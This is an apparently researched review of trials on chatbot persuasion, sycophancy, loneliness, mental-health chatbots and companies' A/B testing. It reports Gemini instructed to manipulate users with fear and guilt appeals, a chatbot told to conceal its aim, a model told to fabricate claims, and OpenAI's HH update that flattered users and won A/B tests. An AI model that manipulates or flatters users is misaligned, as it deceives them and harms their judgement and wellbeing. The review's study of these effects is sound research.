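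Gemini appears most persuasive in finance and least persuasive in health partly because of the cards used for comparison. The manipulative version flipped a larger share of beliefs in health (55%) than in policy (49%), but its effect was smaller in health because the cards there, written as reviews from a focus group, flipped 46% of beliefs on their own.

Only the comparison between the two versions of Gemini shows the effect of the instruction to manipulate. In policy conversations, the instruction raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% but had no significant effect on any outcome. It led to more strengthened beliefs in finance and more flipped beliefs in health. Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations that failed to persuade. The researchers did not randomly assign those appeals, so Gemini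 may have used them with people who were already resisting.

The paper also reports large differences between countries, especially between India and the other two. Those tests combined all three arms, including the cards, so they show that people in different countries change their minds at different rates, but not that Gemini's effect differs between countries. Testing that would require comparing the arms within each country, then comparing those differences across countries.

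### What a flipped belief can show about a person

In finance, the manipulative version of Gemini argued against 502 people, and 327 of them changed sides. Of the 435 comparable people with cards, 153 also changed sides, so some of the 327 would probably have done so without Gemini.

The difference is 30 percentage points (65% minus 35%). At least 30% of people would have flipped with Gemini but not with the cards. If the share is exactly 30%, nobody would have flipped only with the cards. The share could be as high as 65%, in which case 35% would have flipped only with the cards, and the two treatments would have persuaded almost entirely different people. Of the 327 people who flipped with Gemini, somewhere between about 150 and nearly all would have kept their original view with the cards, but no one can tell which ones.

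Even the 35% doesn't show how many people would have flipped if nobody had tried to persuade them, because the cards were persuasive as well. Some of the people who flipped may only have answered a little differently the second time. A move from 48 to 52 counts as a flip, but a move ten times as large, from 95 to 55, does not.

A flip doesn't show what kind of influence caused it. Gemini may have persuaded one person with a sound point about diversification and another with false urgency, and both would count as flips. The researchers therefore call this measure "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics separately. A flip isn't necessarily harmful either, because the researchers randomly chose which fund the model would promote, so some people moved from the risky fund to the safe one.

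### Assigning people to different models

Cheng and colleagues and the DeepMind team gave different instructions to a single model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made the model one of the randomised factors in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. People in the treatment groups talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on a political issue, and the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. People in the control groups had no persuasive conversation.

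In the third experiment, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points out of 100, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok 3 by 9.1 and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 by 8.6. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. The two share a name and are thought to be about the same size, so describing the model in a study only as "GPT-4o" omits an important detail of the treatment. The newer version's factual claims were also accurate 12.5 percentage points less often.

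Random assignment shows that switching between these two versions changes the average effect, but not which feature of the newer version is responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text, but OpenAI does not disclose what it changed. To study size separately, the researchers gave a set of open models the same post-training. Among these models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion.

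The researchers also randomised the persuasion strategy. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across all the randomised conditions, those that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. The researchers see the amount of information as a key mechanism. This is plausible but less certain than the effect of the instruction, because telling a model to use facts may also change the tone or structure of its replies. False claims don't seem to explain the added persuasion. When the team told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

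The average effect also conceals a large difference by initial opinion. The typical condition moved opinions by 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. People who already agree have less room to move, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that opponents are more gullible.

### Telling people what they are talking to

One protective measure is a label saying that the user is talking to an AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of chatbots have had to make sure that users know this since August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom in the week before the rule took effect. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which tried to persuade them on one of 60 political issues, and only the information on the screen differed:

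| Arm | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| No label | +12.6 points |
| Prominent "AI-generated" label | +13.1 points |
| Same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | +6.3 points |

The label made practically no difference. After adjustment, the estimated effect was 0.06 points, and an equivalence test planned in advance ruled out an average effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 98% remembered it. But participants already knew they were talking to an AI, since 98% or 99% said so in every arm, including the one without a label.

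Revealing the chatbot's goal and instructions roughly halved its influence. The researchers told people which position the chatbot would argue for, what method it would use and that it had been instructed to hide its aim. They tested these disclosures only together, so they can't say which part reduced its influence. The disclosures also made people rate the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, which seems fair given its instructions.

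Participants had to stay for at least two rounds. In real use, some people might leave as soon as they saw the disclosure, which would make it more protective, while others might stop noticing it after a few weeks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the disclosure worked differently for people who had supported the policy beforehand. However, the trial could reliably detect a difference between two halves of the sample only if that difference was about as large as the whole effect.

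Cheng and colleagues' second imagined-conflict experiment had a similar result for labels. They told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written every reply. Participants who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less and were less inclined to consult it again. But the stated source didn't significantly change how much a sycophantic reply affected their judgement. A company that measured only trust would have concluded that the label protects users.

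### Reminders during long conversations

Neither experiment tested people who had used a chatbot for months and felt attached to it, for whom reminders matter most. Some laws require repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University question this approach in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Laestadius told The Independent that evidence "does not currently support" the claim that reminders prevent attachment. People may confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge or gossip about them.

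According to University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, the two researchers also think a reminder could make things worse for one subgroup, people who came to the chatbot because they felt lonely. They think it is probably less risky in less emotional conversations. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who get meaningful support from a chatbot. These are hypotheses rather than trial results, and the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

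Evidence is even thinner for prompts to take a break, for which there seems to be no published randomised trial in chatbots.

Researchers could test the concern about lonely users by measuring loneliness first and then randomly assigning people to a version with or without reminders. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on distress among lonely users would take about 390 of them in each arm, by the earlier sample-size formula. If one user in five is lonely and the researchers recruit users of all kinds, they would need almost 2,000 people per arm. That is a large trial, but much smaller than Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

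### From minutes to months

Cheng and colleagues and the DeepMind team measured beliefs and choices on the same day and then told participants about the deception. Telling them was right, but it removed much of the chance to see whether the effects would have lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people up in their first experiment. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, roughly 4 of the original 10 points.

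A change in political opinion that lasts a month is still not a lasting harm, and the persistence of one effect is little evidence that another will last. Kirk and colleagues' single sessions had no significant effect on interest in AI companionship a month later. A half-point reduction in willingness to apologise could end a friendship or disappear once the other person phones.

Short experiments also leave out repetition. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any change survives until the next one. If every conversation adds another 10 points, the total after each conversation climbs towards

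10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points.

But the total may never exceed 10 if later conversations only repeat the same arguments, and it may shrink if the person grows tired of the chatbot. The first conversation looks the same in all three cases, so a one-session experiment can't distinguish them.

Research on chatbots' psychological effects is also limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For manipulation, part of the gap is due to ethics, since Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment. They used low-stakes choices instead, so their largest behavioural effect concerns a bonus of about one pound or dollar. Any estimate of how the same chatbot would affect someone deciding what to do with their savings is an extrapolation.

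## Trials that compare AI use with something other than another version

If people in arm B end the company's trial lonelier than people in arm A, the company knows which version is worse for loneliness. It does not know whether either version leaves people lonelier than they would be with no chatbot at all, because everyone in the trial had one. Suppose people spend half an hour every evening in one of four ways, with these invented average results after a month, on a scale from 0 to 10:

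| How people spend the half-hour | Average loneliness |
|---|---|
| Phoning a friend | 3 |
| Talking to version A | 4 |
| Talking to version B | 5 |
| Watching videos alone | 6 |

B is worse than A, and both are better than an evening alone. To choose between the versions, the company needs only the two middle rows. A school deciding whether to give its pupils a chatbot needs to know what they would otherwise do with the time. Suppose a share p would phone a friend and the rest would watch videos, and each activity has the same average result for both groups. Then

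effect of B = 5 − [3p + 6(1 − p)] = 3p − 1,

effect of A = 4 − [3p + 6(1 − p)] = 3p − 2.

A reduces average loneliness if fewer than two thirds of the pupils would otherwise have phoned a friend, and B does so if fewer than a third would have. If half would have, A lowers average loneliness by half a point and B raises it by half a point. B is one point worse than A whatever that share is, so a trial comparing the two versions can't show whether either one does harm in this sense.

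A trial that compares using a chatbot with not using one adds another unknown for Chloe, which is how she would have spent her evenings without it. Working out the chatbot's effect on her would require knowing that as well as how she would have felt afterwards. When the comparison is with version A, the company at least knows what the alternative was.

### Tappin's argument and the developer's reply

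Tappin argues that much research on chatbots neglects this point, and that the choice of comparator can change an effect's direction as well as its size. He gives the example of a drug, which may look beneficial against a placebo but useless against an existing treatment. He thinks no comparator is correct in itself, but that researchers who want to know how chatbots affect people and society should compare chatbot use with what people would have done otherwise.

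Tappin's main example is Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, one of which compared an approving chatbot with a condemning one. Without a chatbot, someone who has quarrelled with a partner might talk to a friend. The friend would probably take their side more than the condemning chatbot did, and might do so more than the approving one. Cheng and colleagues did compare chatbots' replies with human ones, but Tappin points out that the humans were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. People could therefore be less willing to apologise after talking to an approving chatbot than to a condemning one, but still more willing than after talking to a loyal friend. Tappin has no data on how sycophantic friends are, so this is only a possibility.

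The best reply is that a developer choosing between versions needs the comparison that Cheng and colleagues made. A developer decides how much its model flatters people, but not who their friends are. Tappin accepts that the experiments are well designed to measure the effect of more sycophancy against less. Even if using B is better than spending an evening alone, that would not excuse releasing B when the company could have released A instead. The reply is weaker for a version that attracts new users. If B's warmth draws in people who would otherwise have phoned a friend, a trial among existing users leaves them out.

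Widespread AI use can also change the comparator. Tappin notes that the friend someone would have phoned may be busy with a chatbot too. A trial in which a few hundred people give up AI while their friends keep it can't measure this interference across a whole society.

Tappin describes two experiments in which people used ChatGPT, a web search or neither to look into US crime rates and vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT or a search ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who used neither, with no detectable difference between the two methods. When researchers compared chatbots with information written by experts, the results were mixed, and the chatbots sometimes did worse. Most of this research used older versions of ChatGPT, so current models may do better.

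### Waiting lists and a book club

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot used a waiting list as its comparator. Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health treatment, on 210 adults who had clinically significant depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to four weeks of Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. These are the average changes in depression scores, as Gallagher reports in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (2026):

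| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

People on the waiting list also improved, by more than 40% as much as those who used Therabot. Without the waiting-list group, the researchers might have credited Therabot with the whole 6.13-point improvement among its users.

But Tappin cites research suggesting that being on a waiting list can itself make symptoms worse, perhaps because it is stressful to know about a treatment and not get it. The waiting-list group did improve, but might have improved more if nobody had mentioned a list. Tappin also criticises the university's press release and later media coverage for suggesting that Therabot rivalled human therapy, which the trial did not test. He accepts that a waiting list may be the right comparison for people who would otherwise wait months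 for a therapist.

Chatbots don't always do worse than human comparators. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy. The investigators still thought AI was probably best used as an addition to care or an early intervention, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

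A comparison group can also reveal a benefit when the AI's users show no change. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American students to a wellbeing app with a chatbot, or to a waiting list, for six weeks of term. Scores for "flourishing", a broad measure of wellbeing, stayed level among students with the app and declined among the others, so a study of the app's users alone would have found no benefit on this measure. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster with the app. Depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

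These benefits were small, and most of the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05. Two of the researchers were employees of the company that makes the app, and a third was an adviser with shares in it. The researchers acknowledge that, without an active comparator, some of the benefit could have come from participants feeling supported or wanting to give the expected answers.

Researchers randomly assigned 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups to Rosie, a chatbot for pregnant women and new parents, or to an active comparator, a monthly children's book club. Gallagher reports that the two groups had nearly the same levels of anxiety and depression symptoms after 12 months. The chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on an anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21 (95% interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27 (−1.05 to 0.59).

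Rosie therefore brought little or no average benefit over a book club. The researchers point out that the books and the optional contact with study staff could have helped the book club group, so Rosie may still have been better than nothing. Participants also had little room to improve, since their median scores at the start were only 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression. The researchers paid people 50 cents for each question they asked Rosie, up to $45, so the trial tested Rosie with people who were paid to use it.

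The results are less informative about serious symptoms. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the chatbot group, but the interval runs from 0.70 to 2.36, so Rosie could have reduced it by 30% or more than doubled it.

The tougher comparator in Rosie's trial may partly explain why Therabot succeeded and Rosie failed. But the trials also used different chatbots for different lengths of time, and Therabot's users were much less well at the start.

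### Advice compared with a chat about hobbies

A trial can also compare different conversations with the same model. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 adults in the United Kingdom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Participants in eight of the nine arms asked for advice about their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, with no sign that dropout differed between arms.

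About 75% of the people who had asked for advice said they had followed it. The chatbot also gave suggestions to people who had talked about hobbies, and about 60% of them said they had followed the suggestions.

Straight after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing (interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). The reduction that Luettgau and colleagues report in their abstract (advice "temporarily reduced well-being") is relative to the hobby group, whose wellbeing had temporarily risen. The comparison therefore does not show that advice left people feeling worse than if they had not used the chatbot. The lack of a difference at the follow-up could mean that neither conversation had a lasting effect or that both had the same one. Wellbeing had returned to roughly its starting level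 in both groups, which makes a large shared effect less likely, but only an arm without AI could have tested for one.

The trial also compared versions of the chatbot within its eight advice arms. In half of these arms, the chatbot received personal details about the user, such as their age and questionnaire answers. People with this version had slightly better wellbeing at the follow-up than people whose chatbot lacked the details (0.05, interval 0.01 to 0.08), but no better than the hobby group (0.00, interval −0.06 to 0.06). A developer could reasonably take the first result as a reason to give its advice chatbot personal details, but a health service would have no reason from the second to expect that advice from even the better version will improve wellbeing more than a chat about hobbies.

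Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether the averages hid harm to individuals. In every arm, about 6% to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. If 7% got worse in both the advice group and the hobby group, then by the earlier bounds, the share of people who would get worse after advice but not after talking about hobbies could be anything from zero to 7%.

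This evidence applies to a single conversation with a chatbot that had an extra safeguard. A second model checked GPT-4o's replies and had it rewrite any that seemed harmful. Without that check, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

### Less lonely with a chatbot, and less lonely without one

Tappin describes experiments, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared chatbots with other activities. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to the early model GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell about equally after talking to GPT-3 or the stranger, but did not fall significantly in the other two groups. In another experiment, people who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who did not. In a third,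 GPT-4 reduced loneliness compared with writing a journal.

None of these experiments compared the chatbot with time spent with friends or family. Tappin also objects that the researchers excluded some participants because of answers they gave after the conversation, which can bias the comparison.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict these findings. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The 14-day group also met people in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported by others (0.10).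 The longer break had no significant effect on mood, broader wellbeing or hours of work.

Both sets of findings can be true. De Freitas and colleagues tested conversation for its own sake, and the chatbot did well compared with being alone. Most of Zhao and colleagues' participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and the trial compared using it with whatever they did when they couldn't. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. In response to an open question, about 8% of the 14-day group mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI.

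A trial of two versions would not detect this kind of effect if both versions replaced human contact equally. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, for example, warmer versions had no significant effect on social health compared with colder ones, but both could have reduced or improved it compared with no chatbot. The MIT and OpenAI trial had no arm without a chatbot either.

The deactivation result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. By the last survey of the main study, 14% of the 14-day group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. A difference of 0.10 would disappear if the people who left the one-day group were about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, and those who left the 14-day group were, on average, as lonely as those who stayed. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data to allow for dropout, but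 reweighting corrects only for differences they had recorded.

Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just spent two weeks without AI may feel that it should have done them good. The researchers asked the comparison group to give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem. But the 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80, while the comparison group could earn only $5.71. The money might have paid for activities such as evenings out, although it did not detectably improve participants' mood.

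Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). This estimate is larger than the first, but the effect may not have grown, because the 95% intervals calculated from the p-values overlap heavily (about −0.19 to −0.01 for the first and −0.30 to −0.03 for the second). The 14-day group said they were using AI less than the others, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Perhaps people had renewed friendships that lasted. An effect that lasts like this would spoil a test on the same people first without AI and then with it.

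The study also measures what happens when established users stop, which is not necessarily the reverse of what happens when new users start. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who felt they couldn't manage without AI would probably have refused. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had had accounts longer, but did not vary detectably with daily use.

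### Both comparisons in one trial

Researchers can test how much the comparator matters by including several in the same trial. ReachMD describes one such trial with 1,297 parents whose children were eligible for the HPV vaccine but not known to have received it. Talking to either of two GPT-4o chatbots increased parents' willingness to vaccinate their children compared with receiving no message. But neither chatbot did better than government health materials, which raised willingness by 13.48 points compared with no message. After 45 days, only the government materials still had an advantage over no message. None of the treatments increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination. If the chatbots had been compared only with no message, they would have looked promising for health campaigns, at least at first.

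Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used a similar design for mental health. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This allows comparisons between the two AI systems and between each system and no assigned chatbot. However, with about 62 people per arm, an unadjusted comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about half a standard deviation, five times the effect on loneliness in the deactivation study.

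The company could add a third arm to its own trial, made up of people who agree to go without a chatbot for four weeks. It would need about 1,570 people in each arm to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in a simple comparison of final scores. It should also ask people in the third arm how they spend their evenings, because the result will depend on what they do instead of using a chatbot, such as phoning a friend.

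## Evidence from chatbots in public use

Companies with popular chatbots can run far larger trials than academic researchers can, and they routinely assign users to versions at random. In April 2025, OpenAI ran such a test before updating ChatGPT. The new version did better in the test, but the company withdrew it within days of releasing it to everyone.

### The version that won

The update was to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in A/B tests, and a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were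 more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but says nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Either way, OpenAI chose to rely on its quantitative results rather than its testers' impressions.

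OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG. The restoration took about 24 hours.

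OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but separate tests can't measure their combined effect.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the randomisation failed. The A/B test probably measured HH's average effect on liking and daily return correctly, but it did not measure sycophancy or harm. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals". Liking is a particularly poor substitute for wellbeing here, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic replies even though these made them less willing to apologise. A version can therefore do well in the test because it flatters users, even though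 the flattery makes it risky.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. If GG was the control version, even a test that measured sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG, which was already too sycophantic.

Two things could explain why test users liked HH when the public loudly disliked it. First, a version can please most people and infuriate a vocal minority. Second, once everyone had HH, users could share their most ridiculous exchanges, which may have changed how others saw their own chatbot. That would be a form of interference, and a small test would miss it because its participants can't easily compare notes.

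In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but it will not help users who stay satisfied while they become more dependent.

### Choosing whichever version people come back to

Training on thumbs-up ratings pushes a model towards pleasing people. Choosing between finished versions by their return rates can do the same more slowly. Suppose each new version is equally likely to be more or less useful than the current one, and equally likely to be more or less flattering. A change in either quality moves the daily return rate by one point in the same direction.

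| Usefulness | Flattery | Change in return rate | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | +2 | yes |
| up | down | 0 | no |
| down | up | 0 | no |
| down | down | −2 | no |

If the company releases only versions that raise the return rate, each release will be more flattering than the last, even if the changes are random and nobody at the company wants flattery. Selection by A/B test is a form of optimisation, like breeding plants for yield. If the company selected for usefulness alone, about half of the releases would be more flattering than the last and half less, with no drift on average.

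Choosing between two versions by their return rates is a weak form of optimisation, because the choice supplies at most one bit of information, while training can use millions of examples. It promotes flattery only if flattery raises return rates during the test. A higher return rate doesn't necessarily mean more time with the chatbot. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a three-week test with about 6,700 users per arm. The new version raised retention by 2 to 3 percentage points but left active minutes unchanged, and its sessions were 19% shorter.

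The pressure is stronger when a company also trains its model on signs of engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained other models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used some of these predictions to select training examples. It then ran seven-day A/B tests, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. The main outcomes were two measures of engagement. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Meta checks safety separately, using automated classifiers and people who try to provoke bad behaviour.

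One of these measures, "engagement depth", has the same flaw as comparing heavy users in two arms. It averages over only the users who engaged at all, and the version may affect which users those are. If a new version put off casual users and changed nothing for anyone else, depth would rise even though nobody was using the chatbot more.

Developers can start selecting versions before any user sees them. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Meta uses to decide which versions to A/B test. The tool is built around a model that predicts whether a user will return within six hours. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the tool never predicted a clear effect in one direction when the experiment found a clear effect in the other. But Li and colleagues stress that engagement is not the same as welfare. A user may return within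 six hours because the first answer was useful or because it wasn't. Li and colleagues want people to keep making the release decisions, using A/B tests rather than the tool's predictions.

Slingshot AI chooses system prompts for Ash, its mental health chatbot, by how often users return the next day. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight cycles of this selection. In each, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new prompts, clinical experts reviewed the proposals, and an A/B test of about 48 hours compared them with the current prompt. The winning prompts' measured gains combine to a 29.4% rise in next-day return. This is too high, because chance has usually inflated the largest measured gain in a test. *SAGE*'s corrected estimate is 13.2%.

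Slingshot AI selects prompts partly on whether users return, but it also runs automated checks for safety violations and sycophancy, and a prompt that does worse on these can't be selected. Such checks can stop the drift towards flattery if they are sensitive enough. But if they compare each prompt only with its predecessor, increases in flattery too small to detect could accumulate over many cycles.

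The researchers partly justify their choice of outcome by noting that Ash users who engage more also show more improvement in depression. That association doesn't come from a randomised comparison, and people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app. The researchers acknowledge that the outcomes they ultimately care about, such as changes in symptoms, take too long to measure for each new prompt.

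### What OpenAI checks now

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It promised to act on testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models.

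OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes another check. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. It then counts undesired behaviours in the new replies. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate OpenAI later saw in real use. The method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

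These checks might well have caught HH, because its flattery was visible in its replies. But they cover only the model's replies, not how users fare afterwards. A version could pass all of them and still leave users lonelier, for instance by being so pleasant to talk to that users phone their friends less.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. With the default model at the time, they improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm that extended over several conversations. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. The preference finding is evidence that the summaries don't spoil ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show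 whether fewer people came to harm.

The company also still cared about return rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Consent, and leaving some users without a safeguard

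A company could learn more about the long-term effects of its updates by keeping a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on an old version. *SAGE* explains that Slingshot AI doesn't do this with Ash because the company's policy forbids keeping users on a prompt that it has "strong conviction" is worse. The 13.2% therefore comes from chaining short comparisons together, and no A/B test has compared the latest prompt with the first.

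The policy resembles the medical principle that doctors shouldn't give patients a treatment they know to be inferior. But the evidence that Ash's old prompts are inferior is about next-day return, and only two of the eight cycles had a clear winner on their own. It is still uncertain which prompt is better for users' mental health. In medicine, this kind of uncertainty makes a randomised trial acceptable.

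Withholding protective measures can be harder to justify. A trial should not withhold crisis hotline numbers from half of all suicidal users to find out whether the numbers help. But many other measures, such as reminders that the chatbot isn't human, have uncertain benefits, and withholding them from some users may be better than the likely alternative, which is that nobody gets them. After OpenAI's study with MIT, the company's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company set the idea aside for months. A trial during those months would have given the prompts to half of the participants and tested whether they worked.

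Companies often release features gradually anyway. If they choose at random who gets a safeguard first, the users still waiting serve as a comparison group, and everyone eventually receives it. Companies can also set conditions for stopping a test early. Tests of the chatbot Ash switch back automatically if it follows its crisis protocol less reliably or if the rate of problems rises.

A/B tests also raise a problem of consent, because people often don't know they are in one, whereas people in a trial like Kirk and colleagues' have signed up for research. A company can reply that it is free to give a new version to everyone without asking, so trying it on a few people first can only reduce the risk. This is a good argument for testing before a release, since HH would have reached far fewer people if OpenAI had stopped after its A/B test. It is a weaker argument for testing without telling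 people, because they can't refuse a test they don't know about, and a user in distress may have good reason to refuse.

An independent ethics board judged the Ash study exempt under a US rule for research on records that don't identify anyone. Ash users had opted in to sharing their data, but that is not the same as agreeing to random assignment. OpenAI's plan for an opt-in "alpha" phase would address consent more directly. But the volunteers might not resemble other users, and OpenAI would still have to assign versions at random among them to learn the new version's effects.

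### Heavy users, and users who choose voice

Much of what companies publish about their users involves no random assignment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial with MIT alongside an analysis of over 3 million real conversations. The researchers used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

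OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in a preliminary set of about 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional cues studied appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, text users showed more emotional cues per message. The first result counts conversations and the second averages over messages, but the simplest explanation for much of the contrast is still that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

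Phang and colleagues also compared "power users" of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, who ranked among its top 1,000 users on at least one day, with a random sample of people who used that mode. Power users had more emotional conversations and were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Both groups had access to the same product, so the comparison does not measure differences between versions. The groups could differ in anything that leads a person to talk to a chatbot for hours, including loneliness, illness or unemployment. The survey of 4,076 people was selective in another way, because it reached only those who noticed a pop-up on the website and chose to answer.

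The analysis is better evidence of how unevenly emotional use is distributed. The researchers warn that such use is concentrated in a small group and may not show in platform-wide averages. This would also apply to the averages from an A/B test.

### Rates of crisis, before and after an update

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

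| Sign | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

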